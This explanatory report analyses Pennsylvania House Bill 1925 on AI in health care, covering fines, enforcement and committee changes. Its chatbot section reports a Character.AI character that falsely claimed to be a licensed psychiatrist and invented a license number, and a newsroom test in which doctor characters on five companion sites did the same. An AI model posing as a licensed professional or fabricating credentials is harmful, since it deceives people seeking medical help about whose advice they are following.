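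The bill sets no minimum time for a review, no limit on a reviewer's caseload and no standard of accuracy for reviewers' decisions. Someone who reviews 240 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each and could still produce the required documentation. A fixed minimum would be a crude solution, since two minutes may be plenty for a duplicate request. The departments could instead use their regulatory power to require better documentation, or to make insurers track how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 of 1,000 recommendations would deserve a closer look, although a very accurate program would also produce high agreement.

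### What the bill adds to Act 146

| Subject | Act 146 | What House Bill 1925 would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes a clinical denial | Usually a physician with relevant expertise | No new qualification |
| What the reviewer examines | All relevant medical information, for prior authorization | Individual clinical records, for decisions before, during and after treatment |
| What the insurer records | The clinical rationale, kept for at least three years | Proof that a provider reviewed the records, and records about AI use kept for at least five years |
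| AI's influence on the reviewer | No specific rule | Judgment independent of AI recommendations |
| Pressure on the reviewer | No pay incentives to approve or deny | No penalty solely for rejecting an AI-generated denial |
| What members learn | A summary of review procedures | Whether the insurer uses AI in those procedures |
| How the software works | No specific rule | Evaluation of individual circumstances, and quarterly review |

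The bill's duty to examine records would add less to prior authorization than to decisions during and after treatment, because an insurer that ignores relevant records in prior authorization is probably breaking Act 146 already. Act 146 also requires a physician and a written rationale for denials during and after treatment, but it is less specific about what the physician must read. Under the bill, a patient whose insurer wants to stop paying for a nursing home stay would have a clearer right to have someone examine her own records first.

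House Bill 1925's protection for reviewers also overlaps with existing law. Act 146 bars insurers and plans from dismissing a provider for advocating medically necessary care. That rule seems aimed at doctors who treat patients, but a reviewer fired for overturning a denial might be able to use it. House Bill 1925 would protect reviewers explicitly, including from lesser penalties such as a poor performance rating.

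The most important addition is the requirement that reviewers use independent judgment, but the yearly compliance statement would cover only the rules for the AI. An insurer would not have to attest that its reviewers had read the records or reached their own conclusions.

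## How would the rules be enforced?

State regulators would rely largely on hospitals, insurers, and Medicaid and CHIP plans to report on themselves in their yearly compliance statements. Regulators could then ask for evidence, impose fines or go to court, and the attorney general could sue separately.

### What regulators would receive

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text requires the compliance statement to include only an attestation that the organization's use of AI meets the bill's rules for responsible use. The bill as introduced required much more. Each department would design its own form and could try to add questions about which tools an organization uses and what they do. An insurer might object that the law requires only the attestation, but the department could reply that it is still allowed to request more information.

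Only organizations that use AI for the covered purposes have to file a statement, so it is hard to tell whether a clinic that hasn't filed has no AI, believes its tools are exempt as "static," or is ignoring the law. This is a particular problem for the Department of Health, which licenses hospitals but not ordinary doctors' and dentists' offices. It would have to supervise thousands of small practices without a ready list of those that use AI.

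All three departments must "ensure compliance" and may ask for the information and evidence they need to do so. The chapters on insurers and Medicaid plans also allow the departments to "investigate potential violations," but the hospital chapter omits this power. A private dental office could therefore argue that the Department of Health may send it questions but not inspect it. The omission may matter less for hospitals, which the department already inspects under other laws.

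Organizations would have to keep records about their AI for at least five years, or longer if another law requires it. Pennsylvania hospitals already keep medical records for at least seven years, so an AI result in a patient's chart would fall under the longer period. The bill does not list the records that an organization must create. A regulator investigating a wrong denial from three years ago would want to know which version of the software the insurer used, what information the software received, what it recommended and what the reviewer did next. If the insurer never recorded the version, the five-year retention rule would not help. The departments could fix this when they write their record-keeping policies.

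### What an attestation can show

Suppose two hospitals use the same program to find brain bleeds. One tested it on 5,000 of its own scans, and the other only read the vendor's brochure. Both sign the same statement, so the Department of Health cannot tell which hospital tested the program until it asks for evidence.

A department could not examine every organization that files, and the committee text provides no money for extra staff. If 2,000 organizations filed and a department had the staff to examine 40 a year, the average filer would be examined once in 50 years. The department would do better to choose cases based on complaints, unusual denial rates or reports of patient harm than at random.

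The attestation still has some value. Someone has to ask whether the statement is true before signing it, and an insurer that has attested to compliance will find it harder to claim later that it did not know the rules. Pennsylvania law already makes it a crime to deliberately mislead officials with a written statement. But the bill does not specify who must sign, and a chief medical officer who oversees the tools would have more reason to check them than a compliance clerk.

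A program's results are more useful to a regulator than its inner workings, so the regulator may not need to see the model. Most officials would learn very little from the inside of a large neural network, and even an expert could not judge from it how well the program works in a particular hospital. The Department of Health could ask for the hospital's quarterly reviews, including how many bleeds the program missed. The Insurance Department could pull 200 denials and check whether the reviewers opened the records. To judge whether a program treats groups of patients differently, the department would need approval and denial rates for each group.

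Pennsylvania regulators would not receive any of this automatically. Maryland, by contrast, requires quarterly reports to its insurance commissioner on whether AI was used in decisions against patients, according to the AMA, a national doctors' association. These reports don't prove that a decision was right, but they help a regulator decide what to investigate.

### What the public could see

Documents that an organization submits in response to a department's questions would be confidential and exempt from the state's Right-to-Know Law. This would protect vendors' trade secrets and may make hospitals more candid about their failures. It also means a hospital choosing a product could not learn from the problems regulators had found with it elsewhere.

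The yearly statements may be public. The confidentiality clause for hospitals covers documents submitted under the section on oversight, but the statements come under a different section. The Right-to-Know Law presumes that state agencies' records are public unless an exception applies. A newspaper could therefore probably get a hospital's statement, although readers would learn little from a bare attestation.

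The confidentiality clause in the insurer chapter has a drafting mistake. It protects documents submitted "under this subsection," but the subsection contains only that clause, so nobody submits anything under it. A court would probably read "subsection" as "section," the word used in the other two chapters.

If a department orders an organization to follow a correction plan, patients or members would have a right to a copy on request. The bill does not require anyone to announce the plan, so they would first have to learn that it exists.

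### Fines and the yearly cap

The committee text sets the same fines for facilities, insurers and Medicaid and CHIP plans:

| Type of violation | Maximum fine for each | Violations needed to reach the $250,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing or willful | $10,000 | 25 |
| Negligent | $5,000 | 50 |
| First-time negligent, after a good-faith effort to comply | $1,000, or a correction plan instead | 250 |

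The cap applies to each entity in each calendar year. In setting a fine, the department must consider how serious the violation was, whether it harmed patients, and the violator's record, good faith, size and financial resources.

An organization that breaks a rule despite taking reasonable care would pay no fine, because its violation is neither knowing nor negligent. This softens some of the bill's strictest duties, such as the ban on unlawful discrimination. But the ban on "foreseeable, material risks of harm," if read literally, could lead to a larger fine for a hospital that tests its software than for one that doesn't. A hospital that learns from testing that its software misses five of every 100 brain bleeds would be knowingly creating such a risk and could owe $10,000, while a hospital that never tested would be merely negligent and could owe $5,000. A sensible regulator would not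 punish the hospital that tested, and good faith is one of the factors the regulator must consider.

Each failure to disclose counts as a separate violation. Suppose a hospital sends 400 patients letters about AI-assisted scans and leaves out the disclosure. If the department treats the whole batch as a first-time mistake, the fines would be $1,000 each, or $400,000 in total. If only the first letter qualifies, the other 399 could cost $5,000 each, bringing the total to $1,996,000. In either case, the cap would limit what the hospital pays to $250,000.

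Once an organization reaches the cap, further violations that year do not increase its fines. For example, an insurer that failed to notify a million members would pay at most 25 cents per member.

The same $250,000 cap applies to organizations of very different sizes. Pennsylvania's largest insurers take in billions of dollars a year. For an insurer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is 0.0025% of that revenue, while for a small practice with revenue of $1 million, it is 25%. The department must consider an organization's size, which should protect the practice from a fine that large, but it cannot fine the insurer more than the cap.

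The fines alone would therefore be a weak deterrent for a large insurer. If its software wrongly denied 2,000 scans that cost $1,000 each, and no patient appealed, the insurer would save $2 million, eight times the maximum fine.

The cap could allow more than $250,000 in fines in two ways. It limits the fines a department imposes in a calendar year, regardless of when the violations happened, so a department could arguably impose $250,000 in December and another $250,000 in January. It also applies to a "single entity," a term the bill does not define. If a health system has 20 hospitals that are separate corporations, each may have its own cap, for a total of $5 million.

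An organization could dispute a fine through the usual state administrative procedure and could appeal to Commonwealth Court. The bill gives patients no similar right to challenge a department's decision not to pursue their complaints.

### Stronger remedies

A department could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop breaking the law. This would be useful if a hospital kept using a dangerous tool and treated the fines as a cost of business. A department could also require a correction plan, with or without a fine, and would have to monitor whether the organization followed it.

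For insurers and Medicaid and CHIP plans, the greater threat is a temporary ban on enrolling new members. If each member brings in $7,000 a year, a ban that kept 1,000 people from enrolling would cost an insurer $7 million in yearly revenue, 28 times the cap on fines. The department could order a ban without first asking a court. The bill does not say how serious a violation must be to justify a ban or how long "temporarily" can last. Regulators might hesitate to impose a ban where few insurers compete, because it would leave people there with fewer choices.

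For Medicaid and CHIP plans, the bill also treats any violation as a breach of the plan's agreement with the Department of Human Services, which could then begin enforcement proceedings under its own regulations. Because a plan depends on that agreement for its business, a contract dispute could be more serious than a $5,000 fine.

### The attorney general and patients who want to sue

The bill also treats every violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under the consumer protection law. That law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a practice, order a company to repay its customers and impose civil penalties. The penalties can reach $1,000 for each willful violation, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older.

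The $250,000 cap covers only the fines that departments impose, so it does not limit penalties under the consumer protection law. If the hospital had willfully left the disclosure out of all 400 letters and a court counted each letter as a violation, the hospital could owe $400,000, or $1.2 million if every recipient were 60 or older. These penalties can therefore exceed the department's fines when an organization willfully breaks the rules on a large scale, but the department can fine more for a single violation.

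House Bill 1925 would give the attorney general "exclusive authority" to bring consumer protection cases over violations of its rules, which seems to shut out district attorneys, who can usually bring them too. Individuals also could not sue over violations under the state's consumer protection law. That law normally lets people sue if they lose money because of an unfair or deceptive practice, and a court can triple their damages.

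If an insurer refused a patient an MRI because the software and the reviewer both missed the weakness in her leg, she could appeal the denial and complain to the Insurance Department or the attorney general. If the attorney general sued and won, a court might order the insurer to repay what she had spent on the scan. But she could not force the attorney general to take the case, and the bill gives her no right to sue the insurer herself.

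A patient would keep any claim she has under other laws, because the bill's remedies add to existing ones. Pennsylvania lets policyholders sue an insurer that acts in bad faith, although federal law blocks most of these suits by people insured through a private employer. A patient injured by careless treatment could still sue for malpractice, and her lawyer might cite a violation of the bill as evidence of carelessness.

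The exclusivity clause could even weaken customers' existing right to sue for deception. Suppose an insurer falsely advertises that a doctor personally studies every denied claim. A customer who lost money by relying on the advertisement might be able to sue today. Under the bill, the insurer could argue that the complaint is about its reviewers, so only the attorney general can pursue it. The customer would have a good answer, since a false advertisement is deceptive with or without House Bill 1925, but might have to spend time and money winning that argument.

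### Who answers for a vendor's product

A hospital, insurer or plan would be responsible for making sure that a vendor's AI meets the bill's rules. The bill as introduced applied to vendors directly, but the committee text defines vendors without giving them any duties. A department would therefore have little basis for fining a vendor, and it could request evidence only from the organization that uses the product.

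One good reason to hold the user responsible is that the hospital chooses the tool, sets the sensitivity of its alarms and sees what happens to the patients. The state also has more authority over a hospital in Scranton than over a software company in California.

The weakness is that the vendor may be the only one able to find or fix a fault. Suppose an update makes a program miss twice as many tumors at 40 hospitals. Each hospital would have to discover the problem in its own quarterly review and answer to the Department of Health for it. The vendor could correct the program once for all of them, but the bill would not require it to fix the program or even to warn the hospitals.

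Hospitals could try to solve this by contract, requiring vendors to provide test results, notice of updates and access to records, and to repay any fines the product causes. A large hospital system can probably get these terms. A dentist who buys the same software as thousands of others will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, and may have to rely on the vendor's assurances when signing the compliance statement. If those assurances are wrong, the department would have to decide whether relying on them was negligent.

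### The dispute over duplicate enforcement

The Chamber of Business and Industry objects to giving both the departments and the attorney general power to punish the same conduct. Its June letter to House members, *Oppose H.B. 1925* (Riggleman, 2026), warned of "overlapping enforcement, duplicative penalties" and greater legal uncertainty for employers.

The Chamber is right that the powers overlap. If an insurer failed to tell its members about its AI, the Insurance Department could fine it and the attorney general could sue over the same failure. A Medicaid plan might face a fine, a contract proceeding and a lawsuit. The committee text does not require the agencies to coordinate their cases or reduce one penalty to account for another. They could also disagree about what the rules mean, since only the three departments have to consult when writing regulations.

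One practical argument for giving the attorney general's office a role is that it already hears from people worried about AI denials. Patients often don't know which department oversees their coverage, and an office that takes complaints about both hospitals and insurers may notice a pattern that a single department would miss. Another argument is that the bill caps fines. Without the consumer protection law, a large insurer that broke the rules thousands of times would face no penalty under the bill beyond $250,000 a year in fines, unless a regulator was willing to use a stronger remedy such as an enrollment ban.

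Businesses also benefit because only the attorney general can bring these cases. In its report on the May committee vote, the PA Chamber's *Last Week in the Legislature* criticized a different bill for letting private citizens sue, which it said exposed businesses to costly litigation. House Bill 1925 avoids that risk. The legislature could meet much of the Chamber's remaining objection by requiring courts and departments to consider penalties an organization has already paid for the same violation.

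## Does the bill cover chatbots that claim to be doctors?

No, the committee text of House Bill 1925 has no clause about AI that presents itself as a licensed professional. It imposes duties on facilities, insurers, and Medicaid and CHIP plans, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public is normally none of these. Pennsylvania is suing one such company under a much older law. The lawsuit is easy to confuse with the bill because both made news on the same day.

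The House's floor amendment probably didn't change this. After the final vote, LegiScan still listed the bill under a title that mentions only AI used in facilities, by insurers, and by Medicaid and CHIP plans. Pennsylvania's constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject clearly, so a new duty for chatbot companies would normally have needed a new title. The sponsors' announcement of the vote, on the House Democrats' news page *Health* (2026), also describes rules for "insurers, hospitals and clinicians."

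### Which chatbots the bill would reach

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text counts only state-regulated facilities and people as health care providers. So a chatbot that falsely claims a license can fall outside the bill because nobody behind it is licensed.

If a hospital uses its own chatbot to explain test results to patients, the chatbot's messages would need the AI disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The bill does not forbid the chatbot from claiming to be a nurse, but the Department of Health could argue that such a claim made the disclaimer unclear. The disclaimer rule covers only messages about a patient's clinical information, so a chatbot on the hospital's public website that answers a stranger's questions about chest pain might not need a disclaimer.

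The bill would also cover some online companies. A telehealth company that employs Pennsylvania-licensed doctors to see patients by video probably runs a "clinic," so the rules would cover a chatbot that helps those doctors diagnose patients. A software company that hires one doctor as an adviser is much harder to describe as a clinic.

### The suit against Character.AI

On May 5, 2026, Gov. Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was suing the company behind Character.AI, and a House committee approved House Bill 1925. KYW Newsradio's *AI health care regulation bill advances out of Pennsylvania House committee* reported both events and noted a worry that the bill focused too narrowly on AI use in health care.

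The suit came out of a task force that the Department of State, which oversees the state's professional licensing boards, set up in February. White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, an article for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA, reported that the task force consisted of 12 department employees, whom the department did not name. When the article was published in May, the department had received 18 complaints through a new reporting system. It would not say who filed the complaint about Character.AI. According to the Shapiro Administration's announcement of the suit, the task force also examines whether licensed professionals are using companion chatbots inappropriately.

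Character.AI lets people design characters, give them personalities, and talk with them. A large language model owned by the company, Character Technologies, writes the characters' replies. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) states that the site has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

A department investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, made a character of his own and searched for "psychiatry." He picked "Emilie" from a long list of results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it replied that this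 was "within my remit as a Doctor."

Emilie also told him that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered in the United Kingdom. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said that it was and that it had worked in Philadelphia for a while. It gave a license number, PS306189, which is not valid for a Pennsylvania medical license. By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

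The department filed the suit in Commonwealth Court on May 1, on behalf of the State Board of Medicine. The suit relies on the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practice medicine without a license. The act also forbids anyone who is not a medical doctor to "purport to practice" medicine or to "hold forth as authorized" to practice it. The board can ask a court to stop a violation without showing that the violation injured anyone.

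In its petition, the state asks only for an order that the company stop the unlawful practice of medicine, not for compensation for users or fines. The administration said in its announcement that the state also wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind the company while the case continued.

The company declined to discuss the suit with Spotlight PA. Its spokesperson said the site already carried disclaimers that the characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction." As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the state's claim or on a preliminary injunction, so the allegations remain unproven.

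Kentucky sued Character.AI shortly before Pennsylvania did, but for exposing minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

In June, Spotlight PA checked whether other sites produced the same kind of claim. The newsroom used online articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, White (2026) explained in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. A reporter picked an existing doctor character or, where the site required it, wrote a description to create one. The reporter then listed made-up symptoms, asked for a diagnosis and asked about the chatbot's credentials.

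Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical license and gave a false license number. "Dr. Jenna," a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors," suggested the symptoms could come from depression. It claimed to have practiced for five years and gave its license number as "12345." ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed medical professionals in the same circumstances.

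The Replika result is less alarming than Talkie's. The Replika character first said that it could not give medical advice and recommended seeing a health care provider. It gave a false license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Someone who types that instruction has much more reason to know that the doctor is invented than someone who finds Dr. Jenna already made.

The Becker's article *AI chatbots impersonate physicians in Pennsylvania despite tightening regulations* called the behavior widespread. The test supports that for role-playing and companion sites, where five of the ten produced a false license. It doesn't show how often ordinary users ask for a diagnosis or a license number, or how many believe the answer. The results for the three general assistants suggest that developers can prevent most such claims.

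Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model makes up license numbers like any other detail that suits a character, and that it cannot look anything up in the state's registry. This is a fair account of how these models work, and it means that an invented number could match a real one by chance. The television station WNEP reported in a headline, which the Shapiro Administration included in its list of news coverage, that a bot had supplied an actual doctor's license number. A patient who looks up an invented number will usually find nothing, but if it matches a real license, the patient will find that doctor's record.

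### Can a licensing law reach a fictional character?

Legislators wrote the Medical Practice Act with human impostors in mind. The National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) called the case an early test of how such laws apply to consumer chatbots.

The state sued Character Technologies, and Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes treat a corporation as a "person" unless the context indicates otherwise, so the state does not have to prove that Emilie is a person. The harder question is whether the company is responsible for what Emilie wrote. *No AI Law, No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, notes that a user created the character. Character Technologies could argue that it only supplied the tools, much as a word processor company does not practice medicine when a customer writes a novel about a surgeon.

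That argument works better for Emilie's description than for its replies. A user may have written the words "Doctor of psychiatry," but the company's model produced the license number during the conversation, and there is no sign that a user wrote it. The distinction also matters under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is much less clear that the law protects a company from liability for text its own software writes.

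The state's claim that Emilie practiced medicine is weaker than its claim that Emilie posed as someone authorized to practice it. In the exchange the petition describes, Emilie mentioned a possible condition and offered to do an assessment, but did not carry one out or prescribe anything. Emilie also claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave a license number, which comes much closer to what the act means by holding oneself out as authorized.

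The company's best defense is probably that Emilie is a fictional character. An actor who plays a doctor on television says "I'm a doctor" without a license, and nobody thinks the Board of Medicine could stop the broadcast. The act has to allow this kind of pretending, so a court would need to ask whether users would understand that Emilie was a fictional doctor. It helps the company that the site tells users to treat characters as fiction, that the words "You are her patient" sound like the opening of a game, and that the investigator had made a character himself.

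But a television doctor does not ask viewers about their own symptoms. The investigator described problems a real patient might have, then asked a factual question about the state where he lived. Emilie answered as if the question were serious. Users may give that answer more weight than a disclaimer elsewhere on the page because the answer is more specific. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she was not convinced such warnings get through to users, since people often ask AI about their symptoms much as they would use a search engine.

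Several of the other sites put their disclaimers in the terms of service. These deserve less weight than a label beside the conversation, because few people read the terms, and someone with symptoms of depression is unlikely to look for them after a character has offered help. The strongest disclaimer would come from the character itself when a user asks if it has a license.

The company could also raise a First Amendment defense. In 2012, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military honors, so a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The lead opinion distinguished such claims from lies told to obtain money or other benefits. Pennsylvania could argue that false medical credentials are closer to fraud than to boasting, because people use them to decide whose health advice to follow. The company would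 reply that it gained nothing from Emilie's answer, although it sells a $9.99 monthly subscription.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was protected. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide brought that case, which later settled without a final answer. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported a federal judge's view that algorithms for choosing "interesting" posts are not protected speech. That ruling helps Pennsylvania only a little, because it concerns how a social media feed arranges posts, and a chatbot writes its own sentences.

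Much may depend on how a judge words the order. The state has asked the court to forbid the "unlawful practice of medicine and surgery." That wording repeats the statute and leaves the company to guess whether a user may still act out a scene in an imaginary hospital. An order against telling users that a character holds a real Pennsylvania license would be easier to obey, restrict much less speech, and still stop the conduct that prompted the suit.

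### Laws aimed at false credentials

Some states have passed laws that partly address chatbots claiming to be doctors. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing bans on misleading health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bars AI systems from using words that imply their care or advice comes from a licensed human. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can enforce the law.

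AB 489 would make responsibility harder to dispute in a case like Emilie's, because it covers what a system does as well as how a company advertises it. A company could still argue that a character clearly labeled as fiction does not imply a real license.

Other states have passed narrower laws. Nevada prohibits AI providers from presenting a chatbot or avatar as a therapist, psychiatrist or other mental health professional, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Oregon bars AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse."

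Pennsylvania could add a similar clause to House Bill 1925, but it would fit awkwardly because the Department of State handles unlicensed practice and is not one of the three departments that would enforce the bill. If the state wins its suit, a new law would mainly add clearer wording and perhaps fines. If it loses because the Medical Practice Act does not cover a company's chatbot, the legislature would need a new law to stop chatbots from claiming to be doctors.

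### Pennsylvania's companion chatbot bills

Pennsylvania lawmakers have worked on separate bills about companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. In March 2026 the state Senate passed a bill from Sen. Tracy Pennycuick, a Montgomery County Republican. It would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person, and to refer anyone who mentions self-harm to a crisis service. A House committee received it that month but had not voted on it by June, according to White.

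On September 28, two days before it passed House Bill 1925, the House voted 133-70 for its own version of a children's chatbot safety bill. Rep. Melissa Shusterman, a Chester County Democrat, sponsored it. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reported that the bill would set safety protocols and disclosure requirements for chatbot operators. The attorney general would enforce them, with fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. By comparison, House Bill 1925 would let a department fine a hospital up to $250,000 per year.

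Rep. Joe Ciresi, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, told members that companion chatbots had given out sexually explicit information and failed to discourage suicidal thoughts. Rep. Jason Ortitay, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bill would make companies collect more information about everyone. He argued that a company would have to know a user's age and would end up keeping a record that the user was a child. His privacy concern is valid, because a site cannot give children special protection without some way of telling which users are children.

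Neither bill, as these reports describe it, specifically forbids a chatbot from claiming a professional license. The four changes Shapiro asked the legislature to make would not specifically forbid it either. They are age checks with parental consent, detection of threats of self-harm or violence, periodic reminders that no human is present, and a ban on sexual or violent content featuring children. The reminders would help somewhat, since a user who has just read that Emilie is software has reason to doubt its claim to a medical degree. But a reminder could appear long before or after the false claim, and some users might believe that the state licenses AI doctors.

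Shusterman's bill went to the Senate late in the session. Like House Bill 1925, it would have to start again in 2027 if the Senate did not pass it before the session ended.

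## How did the bill change, who backed it, and where does it stand?

House Bill 1925 passed the House with support from both parties, but it reached the Senate only weeks before the session ended and almost certainly lapsed there. By then a House committee had rewritten much of it. Under the new text, hospitals, insurers, and Medicaid and CHIP plans would send the state far less information about their AI but would have to check it more themselves.

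LegiScan records the votes and most of these dates:

| Date | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Venkat announced the bill | |
| October 6, 2025 | Venkat introduced it, and it went to the House Communications and Technology Committee | |
| December 15, 2025 | The committee held a hearing | |
| May 5, 2026 | The committee adopted amendment A03160 | 26-0 |
| May 5, 2026 | The committee approved the amended bill | 19-7 |
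| September 29, 2026 | The House adopted amendment A04011 | 203-0 |
| September 30, 2026 | The House Appropriations Committee returned the bill to the floor | 37-0 |
| September 30, 2026 | The House passed it | 144-59 |
| October 14, 2026 | It went to the Senate Institutional Sustainability and Innovation Committee | |

### The sponsors and the hearing

Four of the five lead sponsors are Democrats who have worked in health care. Venkat is a physician, Reps. Tarik Khan and Bridget Kosierowski are nurses, and Rep. Greg Scott is an emergency medical technician. The fifth, Rep. Joe Hogan of Bucks County, is a Republican. The bill had 23 sponsors when it was introduced and 32 by the fall of 2026. Only three of the 32 were Republicans, although more Republicans voted for the bill on the floor.

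The December hearing lasted three hours. Witnesses included the state insurance commissioner, two lawyers from the attorney general's office, hospital executives, insurers, a nurses' union, emergency physicians and the consumer group Public Citizen, according to the House's announcement, *House Communications & Technology Committee holds hearing on bill to establish guardrails* (2025). Rep. Joe Ciresi, the committee's chair, said qualified people who consider each patient's circumstances should drive important care and coverage decisions.

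Few witnesses seem to have disputed that. HAP reported that they discussed keeping a "human in the loop" and dealing with bias. The harder questions were what an organization should have to prove, who should see the proof, and what should happen if it breaks the rules.

Hospitals also wanted lawmakers to see what AI already does for them. David Vega, chief medical officer of the WellSpan Health hospital system, wrote that WellSpan was on track to recover 400,000 hours of clinicians' time in 2025, which they could spend on patients instead of administrative tasks. That figure is WellSpan's own. Rules that slowed this kind of AI would have a real downside, but the bill would mostly not affect it, because even the introduced version exempted scribe applications and administrative tools.

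### What the committee rewrote

The committee adopted its amendment unanimously, so the seven members who then voted against the bill had just voted for the new wording. They apparently considered it an improvement on the old. These are the main differences between the Pennsylvania General Assembly's introduced text and the committee's version:

| Subject | As introduced, October 2025 | Committee text, May 2026 |
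|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance statement | What the AI does, a decision tree, a description of its training data, evidence of compliance, and how the organization oversees it | An attestation of compliance |
| Public reports | A yearly summary of the statements from each department | None |
| Vendors | Subject to the law directly | No direct duties; their customers must ensure compliance |
| Review of the AI | "Periodically" | At least quarterly |
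| Internal governance | No separate duty | Written policies, a governance structure and a process for checking compliance |
| Clinicians and reviewers who reject AI's advice | No protection from penalties | Protection in all three chapters, though narrower for insurers' and plans' reviewers |
| Maximum fine for a facility or insurer | $5,000 per violation and $500,000 per year | $10,000 per violation and $250,000 per year |
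| Attorney general | No stated role | Exclusive authority to sue under the consumer protection law |
| Documents that regulators request | No special confidentiality | Exempt from the Right-to-Know Law |

The decision tree was probably the least useful item in the original filing. A decision tree is a chart of steps, such as "if the patient has a fever, check the white blood cell count." Simple rule-based tools work this way and would have met the requirement most easily, but the hospital chapter already exempted validated, static tools, which would include many of them. A large neural network combines too many numbers for any readable chart to describe it.

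Regulators could have learned more from the description of training data. Venkat called AI "a black box decision-making technology" on the day of the committee vote, KYW Newsradio reported. Knowing what data a program was trained on doesn't explain how it reaches a decision, but it can help regulators see where to look for problems. If a program was trained mostly on scans of people under 60, the Department of Health would have reason to ask how well it works on older patients.

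It is harder to see why the committee dropped the summary of what the AI does. A hospital could describe each tool in a few sentences without revealing a vendor's secrets. The department would then know which hospitals use AI to read scans and which use it to predict infections, which would help the department choose whom to examine.

The public reports would have combined the filings and left out identifying details, so patients could not have looked up their own hospital in them. Lawmakers could still have learned how common each use of AI was. Once the filing became only an attestation, the departments would have had little to publish beyond the number of organizations that filed.

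The old vendor clause was also weaker than it sounds. It made vendors "subject to this chapter," but the bill's duties were written for hospitals, insurers and plans, and the departments would have had to work out what vendors were responsible for. Fines on anyone other than a facility or insurer, presumably including vendors, could not exceed $100,000 a year. Dropping the training data requirement along with this clause makes some sense, because without direct authority over vendors, the state would have been asking hospitals to describe data that vendors often keep private.

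In return, the committee made several vague duties firmer. It replaced "periodically," which set no minimum frequency, with "at least quarterly," which is easy to check. The introduced bill asked hospitals to describe how they oversaw their AI, but the committee text requires them to have policies and a governance structure. It also requires records to be kept for at least five years, a period the introduced bill left entirely to the departments.

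The new fines are higher for a single deliberate violation but lower for many violations. An insurer that knowingly broke the rules once could owe $10,000 instead of $5,000. If it broke them 100 times in a year, the Insurance Department could collect at most $250,000, down from $500,000. However, the attorney general could now sue as well. The introduced bill had instead treated violations by insurers and Medicaid and CHIP plans as violations of the Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which the insurance commissioner enforces.

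The introduced version of the bill covered medical offices only if a physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner owned or worked in them. The committee widened this to offices where any state-licensed health care provider is an owner or works, and added nursing homes to the list of facilities.

### Whose requests do the changes resemble?

Hospitals got at least part of what they asked for. In its December testimony, HAP raised concerns about penalties, the protection of confidential and proprietary information, and unclear definitions of AI, and stressed the need for a unified framework across sectors. The committee amended the bill to halve the yearly cap on fines, make documents submitted to regulators confidential, and require the three departments to consult one another so that their rules would match. It also added loose definitions of an AI "model" and "system."

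Jess Boyle of Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gave feedback on definitions, institutional responsibility, technical oversight and disclosure. Boyle wanted the bill to fit how health systems operate while keeping strong safeguards for patients. The committee changed the text on all four subjects. For instance, disclosures would have to be in plain language and would no longer cover "other similar tasks" besides clinical decision making. HAP's account lists these subjects but not Boyle's specific recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the hospital got the wording it wanted.

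State agencies also gained powers. The Insurance Department could investigate potential violations, which the introduced bill had not expressly allowed, and the attorney general could sue. The attorney general's office receives complaints about suspected AI denials, which is a reason to give it a role. Officials from both agencies testified in December, but accounts of the hearing don't show that either asked for these powers.

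The Chamber of Business and Industry wrote to lawmakers twice, which allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. On May 4, the day before the committee vote, Riggleman, the Chamber's director of government affairs, objected to overlapping enforcement, duplicate penalties, "private rights of action, and treble damages." Private suits and triple damages would have come from the consumer protection law, which the introduced bill never mentioned, so Riggleman was probably responding to a draft amendment. The committee may have had more than one, since LegiScan also lists a lower-numbered amendment, A02691, and records all 26 members as not voting on it.

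The text the committee adopted allowed only the attorney general to sue under that law. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry no longer mentioned private suits or triple damages when it wrote to the full House on June 29, but it repeated nearly all its other arguments word for word. In both letters, the Chamber thanked Venkat, the bill's sponsor, for working with interested groups and trying to improve the bill. The letters are good evidence that he negotiated, but not that any particular request led to a particular change.

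### What each group wanted

HAP encouraged a "thoughtful approach" that would let hospitals adopt more AI while protecting patients and their data, and in the testimony it described, hospitals didn't ask the committee to reject the bill. This is conditional support at most. HAP made its statement in December, five months before the committee adopted its text, so we can't infer from it what HAP thought of that text.

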